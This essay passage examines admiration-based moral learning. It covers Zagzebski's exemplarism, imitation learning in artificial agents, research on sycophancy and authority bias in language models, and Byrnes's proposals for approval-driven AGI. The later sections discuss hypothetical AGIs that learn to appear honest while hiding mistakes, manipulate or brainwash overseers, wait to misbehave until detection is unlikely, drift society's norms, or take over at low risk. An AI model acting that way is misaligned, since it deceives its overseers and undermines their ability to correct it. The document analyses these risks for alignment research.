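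One problem is that people admire the wrong people. Birondo (2017), in a review also called *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, discusses one of Zagzebski's heroes, Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector and former thief. Socha risked his life for months to hide people in the sewers from the Nazis. But at first he helped only because they paid him, and he apparently hoped that helping them would make up for his past sins. Birondo suggests that some people will admire his courage but also have moral concerns. He also asks about the September 11 attackers, who might seem courageous to anyone who shared their aims.

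Zagzebski replies that we should trust admiration only when it survives reflection, which means comparing it over time with everything else we believe and feel. She accepts that we can be wrong about a particular exemplar, as we can be wrong that some liquid is water. But she thinks we can't be wrong about most exemplars, because the people we point to fix the meaning of "good person". She says that if another group routinely pointed to brutal and greedy people, they would mean something different by "good".

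The test of reflection would help an apprentice who found the builder's ledger, since she could hardly go on admiring his honesty. It would help less if she had grown up among people who admired clever cheating even after careful thought. Birondo thinks the test is broadly right but that Zagzebski needs to say more about disagreements between cultures. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, also has doubts about exemplarism and prefers an approach based on Smith's impartial spectator.

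Zagzebski herself raises another objection, that people often admire someone without doing anything about it. She admires Robert Falcon Scott, who died with his companions on an expedition to the South Pole, but she has no wish to go there, even if she were sure to survive. She replies that she still wants to be like Scott in one way, because she wants to be the kind of person who could do such a thing.

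Exemplars can also be too good to copy. Grigoletto (2018) argues that problems arise when ordinary people try to emulate heroes and saints. Zagzebski advises working on an exemplar's traits before copying his acts, and beginning with someone only somewhat better than oneself. The apprentice might first imitate an older apprentice who admits to a flaw when a buyer asks, and later try to match the builder, who turns the buyer away.

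The reply about Scott makes the urge to imitate very hard to disprove, since a person can want to be braver all her life without doing anything brave. Zagzebski does say researchers should test whether admiration leads to imitation. Van de Ven's 2017 study gives her some support, though only from people's memories of what they had wanted.

Zagzebski also leaves open how admiration produces the urge. Byrnes's objection to Path 1 applies here too, so she would need to explain why the apprentice keeps finding it rewarding to turn buyers away. The apprentice may be imagining approval, or she may be satisfied to have met a standard she now holds as her own. That satisfaction would not depend on the builder. Even after finding his ledger, she could still admire the man she thought he was, as she might admire a character in a novel, and try to be like that man.

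## Artificial agents that copy experts without a reward for esteem

It is hard to study people who don't care what anyone thinks of them, because even someone alone may be imagining an audience. Programmers choose an artificial learner's rewards, so they can leave out any reward for approval. If the learner still copies experts, copying doesn't have to depend on a reward for being liked or admired.

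### A learner that earns points only for reaching goals

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of such an agent, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. The agent moves around a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the correct order and loses a point for each one it enters out of order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent has to work it out. With five spheres, a random guess is right one time in twelve.

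A second player, the expert, knows the order and goes from sphere to sphere. The agent earns nothing for following the expert or matching its movements, unlike in value shaping, where seeing someone choose an action counts as a small reward. The agent also can't win the expert's good opinion, because the expert during training is a simple program that doesn't form opinions.

The agent learned by reinforcement over many episodes, but points alone were not enough. The researchers also gave it a memory, made the expert disappear and reappear at random during training, and made the tasks harder as the agent improved. An extra training signal, the "attention loss", trained the agent's neural network to track the expert's position. In tests with five spheres, the agent scored nothing if the researchers left out the expert, the memory or the attention signal. Without an expert, it learned to avoid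 the spheres altogether.

The attention signal is the most social part of the design. The 2022 preprint of this work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, compares it to the inborn tendency of people and many animals to look at moving bodies. The signal helps the agent notice the expert, but it would work just as well if the expert disliked the agent.

### What the agent kept after the expert left

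An agent could score well by trailing behind the expert without learning anything. To check for this, the researchers compared its scores on new tasks when the expert stayed throughout (A_full), left halfway (A_half) or never appeared (A_solo). With E as the expert's own score, their measure of cultural transmission is

½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

If the expert scores 20, an agent that can only follow might score 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, which gives 0.75. One that remembers the route after the expert leaves might score 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert scores the same in all three, which gives 0. The best agent reached 0.85 in open landscapes with four spheres, where the expert was a recording of a human player.

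The agent earns the same points for visiting the spheres in the correct order or in its exact reverse. In 1,000 trials reported in the preprint, every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. The agent was therefore using what the expert did, and wasn't just becoming more active when the expert was present.

The agent also copied mistakes. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route and left, the agent kept following that route even though it was losing points. Experts had shown it correct routes throughout training, so it had never needed to learn when to ignore an expert, and its network no longer changed during the tests. A learner that gets no reward for approval can therefore keep a copied habit, at least for a while, after the habit stops being useful.

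In a simple landscape that never got harder, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and eventually to find the order by testing guesses. It outscored the expert, and its copying faded once it no longer needed the expert's help. When the researchers kept making the tasks harder, the agent continued to copy.

These results show that engineers can build a learner that copies and remembers without rewarding it for esteem. But the agent had only one expert to watch, so it never had to choose between experts. The preprint mentions prestige bias only as a way people find better exemplars. The agent also learned routes that usually earned it points, which is closer to learning a skill, such as bending planks, than to learning a scruple.

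### Agents that choose whom to copy

Some artificial learners choose their teachers. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes robots that can ask several experts for demonstrations. For each request, a robot picks the expert whose teaching has improved its competence the most so far. An apprentice who followed this rule might ask a boatbuilder about planks and someone else about sails, without needing to know either person's reputation.

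In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before each choice, an agent could look at what another agent had chosen and earned in the previous round. Each agent received only its own payoff and gained nothing when others copied it.

The researchers first tested a hand-written program that chose whether to learn from its own experience or a particular peer's, and then chose an option. It favoured whatever had yielded high rewards, with a bonus for things it had rarely tried. It earned about 0.26 more per round than a similar program that couldn't observe its peers, mainly because it found good options sooner.

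Three language models did not clearly benefit from seeing their peers. They earned 30% to 52% less for each token (a small unit of text) they generated, though only the largest drop was statistically clear. When agents running one model, GPT-OSS-20B, copied an option, it was better than the best one they had found alone in 93% of the cases that allowed a comparison. But these agents soon crowded onto a few options and stopped looking for better ones. Agents running another model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes deliberated for so long that they had no tokens left to make a choice. They completed 81% of their turns, compared with 98% when they worked alone.

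The lack of a reward for esteem can't explain these failures, because the hand-written program had no such reward yet benefited from its peers. The language models are also a less clean test of learning without approval, since developers commonly train such models on human ratings.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found that language-model agents searching a grid copied their neighbours more than people did. Their copying was also less closely related to how much they earned than that of any other kind of agent tested. However, the study counted any guess close to a neighbour's previous guess as copying, and the language models tended to start near the centre, so some of the apparent copying may have been coincidence.

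The robots and the hand-written program rate others by their results, which is success bias. A designer could add how often others had copied each peer as another clue to who was worth watching. The program would then have a simple form of prestige bias, but still no reward for its own standing.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple agents copy strategies with higher payoffs because their designers programmed them to, while language-model agents propose norms and adopt them by vote. Neither kind of agent has to learn a burdensome norm from someone it admires.

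### A definition of admiration that a program can use

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) tries to express admiration in formal logic, starting from Zagzebski's exemplarism. In its definition, one agent admires another's action if it is pleased and believes that the other did something good. An agent can't admire itself. An action is good if the states of the world it brings about are worth more in total than those it ends, up to some chosen point in the future.

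If an agent admires someone often enough, that person becomes its exemplar. The agent then looks for traits, which are kinds of action the exemplar repeats in similar situations. If the builder tells the truth to a farmer, a priest and a harbour master, the agent can infer that he tells the truth to everyone, and it adopts the same rule. The exemplar's opinion of the agent has no effect on this process.

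The researchers extended a theorem-proving program to work with these definitions and tried it on a small example, which took 3.6 seconds. A seller truthfully describes two items, one new and one old, while a second agent observes. The second agent learns a form of honesty from the seller and answers truthfully when someone asks about a third item.

The example omits the most important step here, coming to admire someone, because the researchers told the program that the second agent already considered the seller an exemplar. The definition also requires values for different states of the world, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of those values to future work. The agent needs these values before it can admire anyone, whereas Zagzebski wanted admiration to help us find out what is good.

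The honesty it learned is conditional too, since the rule is to state what one believes to be true if saying so has positive value. If the values counted only the apprentice's income, she could follow this rule and still keep quiet about a flaw in a hull.

Byrnes's objection to Path 1 doesn't apply to this agent, because a rule makes it keep acting on a trait without any reward. This is a reasonable way to design a machine, but it doesn't explain what keeps a human apprentice honest.

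### Imitation and approval in language models

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers to requests. Both stages are forms of imitation. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This stage rewards answers that win approval, though that doesn't mean the model wants to be liked.

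Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of preference training, can have this effect. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a system trained to predict their preferences will learn to score agreement highly. Training a model to earn high scores from that system can then make the model more sycophantic. The paper proves that this happens when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers that score well.

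In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters in practice. They tested three families of open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion (50% would be neutral), and how often it protected a user's self-image when giving advice.

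| Measure | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Dropping correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Dropping correct answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Agreeing with opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
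| Agreeing with opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Protecting self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Protecting self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose much more, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check. After learning from examples, the models were already about as sycophantic as they were at the end of training.

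This doesn't show that sycophancy arises without approval, because other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training. A model could therefore pick up the effects of ratings by imitating their answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by an internal measure. The models were also small, with three to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

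Pre-training has a similar problem. People wrote much of the text, and many of them wanted to please someone, so a model might learn to write as people do when they want approval, even if it is never rewarded for getting approval.

### Deferring to a professor and giving in to a user

Sycophancy may be more than one kind of behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim that a particular answer was right, and varied who made the claim, from a professor who specialised in the topic to a stranger who was nearly always wrong.

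Models that had only been pre-trained already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Attributing a wrong answer to the professor multiplied its odds by roughly 2.7 compared with mentioning it without attribution. Attributing it to the stranger had about the same effect as mentioning it. Learning to predict text could produce this difference without any reward for approval, since people who write about professors' claims often treat them as true.

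The pattern was different when the researchers challenged a model's correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pre-trained models dropped their answers no more than about 20% of the time, except when one model had low confidence. The released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones.

This behaviour was already present after fine-tuning on examples, so ratings alone do not explain it. Preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family it increased at each stage. Yao and colleagues can identify the stage at which a behaviour appears in these models, but not what in that stage produces it.

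Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found stronger deference in finished models. They added a note citing "the verified source" in support of a wrong answer. The note overturned between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They also looked inside some of the models for patterns of activity associated with trusting a source or agreeing with a user who claimed to be an expert. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by about 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 and with wrong users by 42. Two other models showed a similar split, but in a fourth the two were not clearly separate.

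In some models, deferring to a source is therefore at least partly separate from agreeing with a user. The apprentice could likewise trust the builder about timber without trying to please him. But a note calling a source "verified" only tells the model that the source is reliable, and doesn't show it anyone freely deferring to that source.

Cues closer to prestige also affect models. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. Endorsements of wrong answers misled the models more as the endorser's stated expertise rose, and made them more confident in those answers. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that associating someone with a prestigious institution raised the scores that four models gave by an average of 0.185 points (95% confidence interval 0.093 to 0.275).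 The effect is small, since average scores in a related experiment were about 7.5.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on approval. To do that, researchers could fine-tune a pre-trained model only on answers from people who had no reason to please anyone. They could then train one copy on which answers people liked and another on which answers were correct, using the same questions and the same number of comparisons. If only the first copy became more likely to give in to users, that would be much stronger evidence that training on approval was the cause.

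Even a model that had learned only from text could reproduce norms. It might continue a story about a scrupulous boatbuilder by having him turn a buyer away because of a hidden flaw. But unlike the model, the apprentice gives up income when she turns away a real buyer. A machine's ability to copy the scruple without a reward for esteem doesn't show that she learned it that way, or that she would keep it if she didn't care what anyone thought of her.

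## Proposals for an AGI that takes its norms from people it admires

A machine can write convincingly about a scrupulous boatbuilder without having any scruples itself. Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how to give a machine scruples. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he looks for ideas in the drives that sometimes make people kind and honest, including the wish for approval. He has in mind "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn by reinforcement, as he thinks the brain does. Its programmers would choose its reward function, the code that determines what it finds rewarding.

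Byrnes imagines that a team has already built such a machine, that it lies and cheats whenever this brings reward, and that the team asks him what to change. He also assumes that other teams will probably do the same within a year or two, so the machine also has to help people protect themselves from worse machines that others may build.

### Keeping approval and leaving out status

Byrnes would start with two rewards that he thinks people have, Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. On its own, it would be dangerous in a very powerful machine, because the surest way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward works against this by making people care about norms, what others want and what sort of person they are.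 A machine that took pride in respecting people's wishes would have a reason not to treat them this way.

He would leave out several other human traits, including spite, bloodlust and status-seeking. Spite looks fairly easy to remove, because programmers could make the machine class everyone as a friend. Even this might cause trouble, because the machine may need to echo people's feelings to respond to them, and it could not echo a feeling it never had. A commenter on the post suspects that friendship and enmity come from the same processes, and that separating them would get harder as the machine became more capable.

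Status-seeking is harder to remove because it comes from the same reward as norm-following, so programmers can't simply delete one and keep the other. They might still influence what the drive becomes. A wish for approval can turn into pride in being honest or into a craving for admiration, and Byrnes's proposal depends on getting plenty of the pride and little of the craving.

### Two routes to pride in a virtue

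Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends and favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is wonderful. He sees his friends' pleasure when he talks about wine, and he imagines it when they aren't there. Eventually he is proud of being a man who knows about wine. This is much like Path 2, in which a fan skateboards because her idol would approve, except that the activity has become part of how Bob sees himself.

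On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine. When he sees someone enthusing about it, whether a neighbour or a character in a film, he gets excited and begins to admire that person. He then wants the approval of these people, all of whom would approve of a wine connoisseur.

Byrnes suggests a second mechanism for this route, in which Bob's own pleasure in wine influences his sense of how other people feel when he talks about it. Byrnes leans towards explaining this as one thought interfering with another, without any false belief, though he is still unsure how this would work. He used to explain it as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, but a clever AGI would soon correct such a belief.

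The two routes are ends of a spectrum. The apprentice might be proud of her honesty because she admires the builder and he prizes honesty. Or she might hate not knowing why a hull leaks, and have come to admire the builder because he traces every leak to its source. In both cases she ends up wanting his approval, but in the second her own enthusiasm led her to him. The objection that ruled out Path 1 doesn't apply to the second case either, because finding the cause of a leak still satisfies her when she isn't thinking about the builder.

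### An AGI that wants one man's approval

Programmers who took the person-first route would have an advantage over parents, who, as Byrnes points out, can't stop their teenagers from admiring terrible people. The programmers could use a video classifier that recognises who is on screen to choose whose approval the AGI finds rewarding. Suppose they choose Hugh, who values honesty. The AGI solves problems for Hugh and receives a reward when he seems pleased with it.

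The programmers have chosen Hugh, but they have much less control over how the AGI will please him. Hugh may smile when it admits a mistake, when it agrees with him, or when it hides a mistake so well that he never notices. He shows approval each time, even when the AGI isn't being honest. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to come across in ways that Hugh likes, rather than to be an AGI that Hugh would like if he knew everything about it. It would have something close to an ordinary drive for status, and would lie whenever a lie pleased Hugh more than the truth.

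An invented example shows why honesty is harder to learn. Hugh reads 100 reports from the AGI. Ninety are honest and look honest, eight are dishonest but look honest, and two are honest but look evasive. He approves of the 98 that look honest. The rule "Hugh likes reports that look honest" predicts his reaction every time, whereas "Hugh likes honest reports" is right only 90 times. A learner that already knows how a report will look to Hugh can't predict his approval any better by also considering whether the report is honest.

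Byrnes considers the possibility that the AGI would learn to win approval by good means before it discovered sneaky ones. If programmers stopped updating its motives in between, they might lock in the good ones. He doubts this would work, because he thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty. How the AGI comes across affects how Hugh reacts a moment later, and a learning algorithm that makes predictions will pick up on that early. The programmers would also struggle to know when to stop the updates. While the AGI was too clumsy to fool Hugh, it would behave much the same whether it wanted to be honest or only to look honest, so they might lock in the wrong motive.

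Byrnes was more hopeful about Hugh earlier in the year. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he imagines a man, Alex, who greatly admires Hugh and takes pride in being honest. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he would not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he was honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh if it worked, but Alex has to think about it before he plays it, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the plan.

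Byrnes compares this with a distinction that the researcher Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that tries to get a high rating from a person can succeed by brainwashing him. An agent that instead judges each plan by what the person would think of it now should reject brainwashing. Byrnes thinks pride can make people behave like the second kind of agent, at least sometimes.

Considering what the imagined Hugh can see makes the two posts easier to reconcile. Alex's safeguard works because his imagined Hugh knows about the whole plan. An AGI whose rewards had all come from Hugh's reactions to finished reports might imagine a Hugh who sees only the finished report, and that Hugh would have nothing to object to.

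### Honesty from a dislike of confusion

Because of these doubts, Byrnes would rather make the AGI honest by the desire-first route. He would give it an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It should then come to admire people who work things out and explain them clearly, and take pride in doing the same. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself.

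The dislike of confusion would not make the AGI safer by itself, since an agent with any goal, even a harmful one, has reason to avoid confusion. Byrnes wants the AGI to have the pride because it could make the AGI tell people what it has worked out even if they would rather not hear it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he calls such a machine a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would read everything, think about the dangers from future AI and discuss the options with people. This is his favourite plan, although he says that he hates it and expects it to fail, and that the others he can think of seem even worse.

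One advantage is that people with this temperament exist, so designers can learn from how such people go wrong. But Byrnes admits that nobody who understood algorithms and knew nothing about humans would propose such a roundabout way of making a machine honest. In his dialogue with himself, the pessimist is terrified of relying on this method while the AGI gains power and perhaps rewrites itself. The optimist is encouraged, because if the human example suggested one idea that nobody would otherwise have had, people may still find simpler ones.

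The route also gives up some of the control that made Hugh attractive. An AGI that admires whoever shares its enthusiasms will partly choose its own exemplars, and a person can explain things beautifully while having few other virtues. It is also unclear how a love of understanding would lead to norms that have little to do with truth, such as letting older people land their boats first. Byrnes suggests that people may come to compassion by a desire-first route too, learning that compassionate people are good to have around and then taking pride in being compassionate themselves. But an AGI that rarely needs anyone's help might never learn this.

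Byrnes would still keep some reward for the approval of real people. He wants the AGI to share its insights with them, so they have to matter to it. He also thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, and bad ones, such as flattery and brainwashing. He hopes to balance these motives, but he doesn't say how strong each should be.

### Whether norms survive when nobody can catch the agent

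The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue thinks that honesty depends on the risk of being caught. An apprentice who sells a flawed hull, for example, always runs some risk that the buyer will find out. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because that could happen. A superintelligent AGI could devise lies that nobody had a realistic chance of exposing, so it would never imagine being caught. On this view, the wish for approval makes people cooperate because they are about equally powerful and can catch and shame one another. An AGI that brainwashed people into adoring it might also alter their brains so they could feel more adulation than anyone can today.

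The optimist replies that some motives don't aim at anybody's future reaction. For example, a person who cares how a cartoon character would judge her can't brainwash the character. The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into stories in which their fictional hero compliments them, but the optimist thinks this is too rare to matter.

The optimist also examines Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily disagree with people in public and let them think less of him if he is confident that he is right. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement would probably worry him more. Byrnes concludes that he is proud of being honest and correct, and hates to fail at this even in private. The distinction matters a great deal for an AGI, because one that only feared getting caught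 would wait to misbehave until it had a really good plan for avoiding detection.

Commenters offered less flattering explanations. One suggested that a person who is sure he is right may also expect his peers to agree eventually, and so be giving up some approval now for more later. Another, responding to *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, thought the wish for approval might serve long-term cooperation, since Hugh would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick. If either is right, honesty still depends on how other people will eventually react, which a powerful enough AGI could control.

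The pessimist's second argument is that even genuine pride depends on occasional contact with people who can object. People's judgment and behavior deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power. One leader is weak evidence, and Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. The optimist adds that if humans do need this contact, programmers may be able to adjust whatever creates the need in an AGI.

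That adjustment might not be possible, because the AGI faces a dilemma about whether to keep learning. If it keeps revising its sense of honesty according to people's reactions, it will eventually face situations, created by new technology, in which those reactions no longer track honesty. If it stops revising, its sense of honesty may no longer fit the world as it acquires new ideas. Byrnes finds both options unpleasant but thinks that AGI, like people, will mostly have to keep revising. A commenter worried that an imagined audience makes the problem worse, because nothing corrects the audience's approval if it diverges from what is good. A real Hugh can at least protest, although an AGI can also manipulate him.

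An AGI could also slowly change its admirers without breaking any norms. If the apprentice persuades the village, a little each year, that finding hidden flaws is the buyer's responsibility, she may end up selling flawed hulls with everyone's approval. The pessimist fears that an AGI that wanted to maximize people's pleasure would shift society's norms in this way, perhaps without intending to. The optimist expects an AGI with foresight to notice the pattern and object to it. That would require it to care about the norms people have now, not just about following whatever norms exist at the time.

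Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. Replying to comments on the earlier post, he argued that some people, even if only a few, stand by their principles when nobody will find out or everyone will scorn them, which shows that a brain can do it. But a commenter pointed out that the people who make the world better may do so partly because their intelligence is limited. Designers can't rely on a similar limit in AGI, because someone else could copy the design and remove it. This is a serious difficulty, since no person has ever had as much power as Byrnes imagines AGI having.

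Another commenter proposed making AGI averse to risk instead, so that it would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes answered that the offer only works while people control what the AGI can get, because an AGI that could act freely might take whatever it wanted at little risk. The commenter agreed that a superintelligence acting freely, with no rival machines, could take over at fairly low risk to itself, and suggested letting it control the account that pays it, so that it would be sure of getting paid. But people would then depend on it to remain satisfied with its payment.

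### Treating prestige only as evidence

Programmers could avoid some of these problems by leaving out Approval Reward. The AGI would notice whom other people defer to, infer who knows most, and copy those people in order to be right. Byrnes doesn't assess this design, so what follows is an inference from how prestige bias works.

Such an AGI would have no wish to flatter Hugh, but it would have reason to defer to him only while he knew something it didn't. Suppose that the apprentice and the builder each estimate how long to steam a plank, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. To get the best combined estimate, she should give his a weight of

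s²/(s² + t²)

where s is the standard deviation of her errors and t is the standard deviation of his. If her typical error is twice as large as his, his estimate should get 80% of the weight. If they are equally accurate it should get 50%, and once her typical error is a quarter of his, only about 6%. Having learned from him, she probably also shares some of his mistakes. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, his weight in the last case falls to zero.

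Bhoopchand and colleagues saw something similar when their agent outscored its expert and copied it less. This is not a concern for skills, since an AGI that knows more about timber than the builder should steam planks in its own way.

Norms may be different, because whether a seller has been rude to a buyer plausibly depends on what people think, while whether a plank cracks does not. If human judgment settles what counts as right, an AGI can't outgrow the need to consult it, just as a brilliant chess player can't discover that bishops move like rooks. But the AGI might learn to predict better than Hugh what people in general would judge right. It would then still depend on human judgment but have no reason to defer to him in particular.

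If people's judgment makes something right, an AGI might try to make things right by changing their minds. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify that it should follow the judgments people hold now, or those they would reach without interference. But if right and wrong don't depend on human judgment, norms are more like skills, and a more capable AGI may have reason to stop deferring to people about norms too.

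Exemplarism does not prevent this. Zagzebski holds that good people fix the meaning of moral words, but she accepts that people can be wrong about a particular exemplar. A more capable AGI could therefore study the builder and tell the village that he is not honest, and it might be right. Govindarajulu and colleagues likewise accept that a person can become an exemplar or stop being one over time.

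An AGI with this purely epistemic prestige bias would also need a reason to act on what it learned. Like the tax inspector, who had no wish to build boats, it might have no wish to follow the norms it had learned. It could know that people disapprove of selling flawed hulls and still sell them. Designers would have to add some other reward, or a rule that made it comply.

Designers could make deference part of the AGI's goal. *Approval directed agents*, on the online reference site Arbital, describes such a design by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent called Arthur acts on the judgment of an overseer called Hugh. Arthur can be much smarter than Hugh because it can rely on how Hugh would rate an action if he had powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur still has a reason to defer when it knows more than Hugh, unlike an agent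 that defers only to be right.

Demski identified two difficulties with this, which Byrnes discusses in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. No real person could rate so many actions, so the agent has to learn a substitute for Hugh, and the substitute may come to differ from him. Hugh may also not understand a plan in some new branch of physics, and then even an accurate substitute wouldn't know how to rate it. Christiano proposed ways to deal with both difficulties, but Byrnes mostly doesn't believe they would work.

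### Choosing exemplars and protecting the choice

Someone has to choose whose conduct or judgment an AGI should start from. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) suggests that each culture could choose exemplars for its machines democratically. This would give more people a say, but voters may prefer a generous moneylender to an honest boatbuilder. The paper also warns that the records of historical exemplars are probably too small for a machine to learn from by imitation, and that they describe situations unlike today's. Living exemplars would help, but designers would need examples of how they behave in many realistic situations.

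Exemplars may be easier to choose for a machine with a particular job than for an AGI that does almost everything. According to *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), some work on virtuous machines emphasises a machine's function and role, which makes it possible to say which traits the machine needs. A machine that inspects hulls needs candour more than generosity, so its designers could look for people known for candour.

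With Byrnes's video classifier, the programmers choose whom the AGI admires. Whoever they picked would become an obvious target for anyone who wanted to influence the AGI, since changing what pleases Hugh might change what the AGI does. One commenter also asked what would happen if an AGI came to want approval from other AGIs instead of from people, and the group's values then drifted.

An AGI that found its own exemplars by watching whom people defer to would face a different problem. Deference in a village is hard to fake because it takes time and effort, but online a person can buy followers or write software that imitates them. AGIs could also distort the evidence without anyone meaning to deceive. If 1,000 copies of one AGI inspect the same boat, make the same mistake and start following its builder, he gains 1,000 followers from one judgment. Designers could tell the AGI to check the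 results of the people it copies. This would expose a builder whose planks crack, but it would be less useful for judging a builder's scruples, because a dishonest builder can be very successful.

Even an AGI with no wish for esteem might have reason to manipulate these cues. Suppose its task is to sell as many hulls as possible, and it must follow the standards of the most respected builder in the district. It could praise a careless builder until the village respected him most, and then adopt his standards. Programmers could prevent this by fixing the list of exemplars in advance, but then the AGI would keep following the seemingly scrupulous builder even after someone found a ledger showing he had been selling flawed hulls all along.
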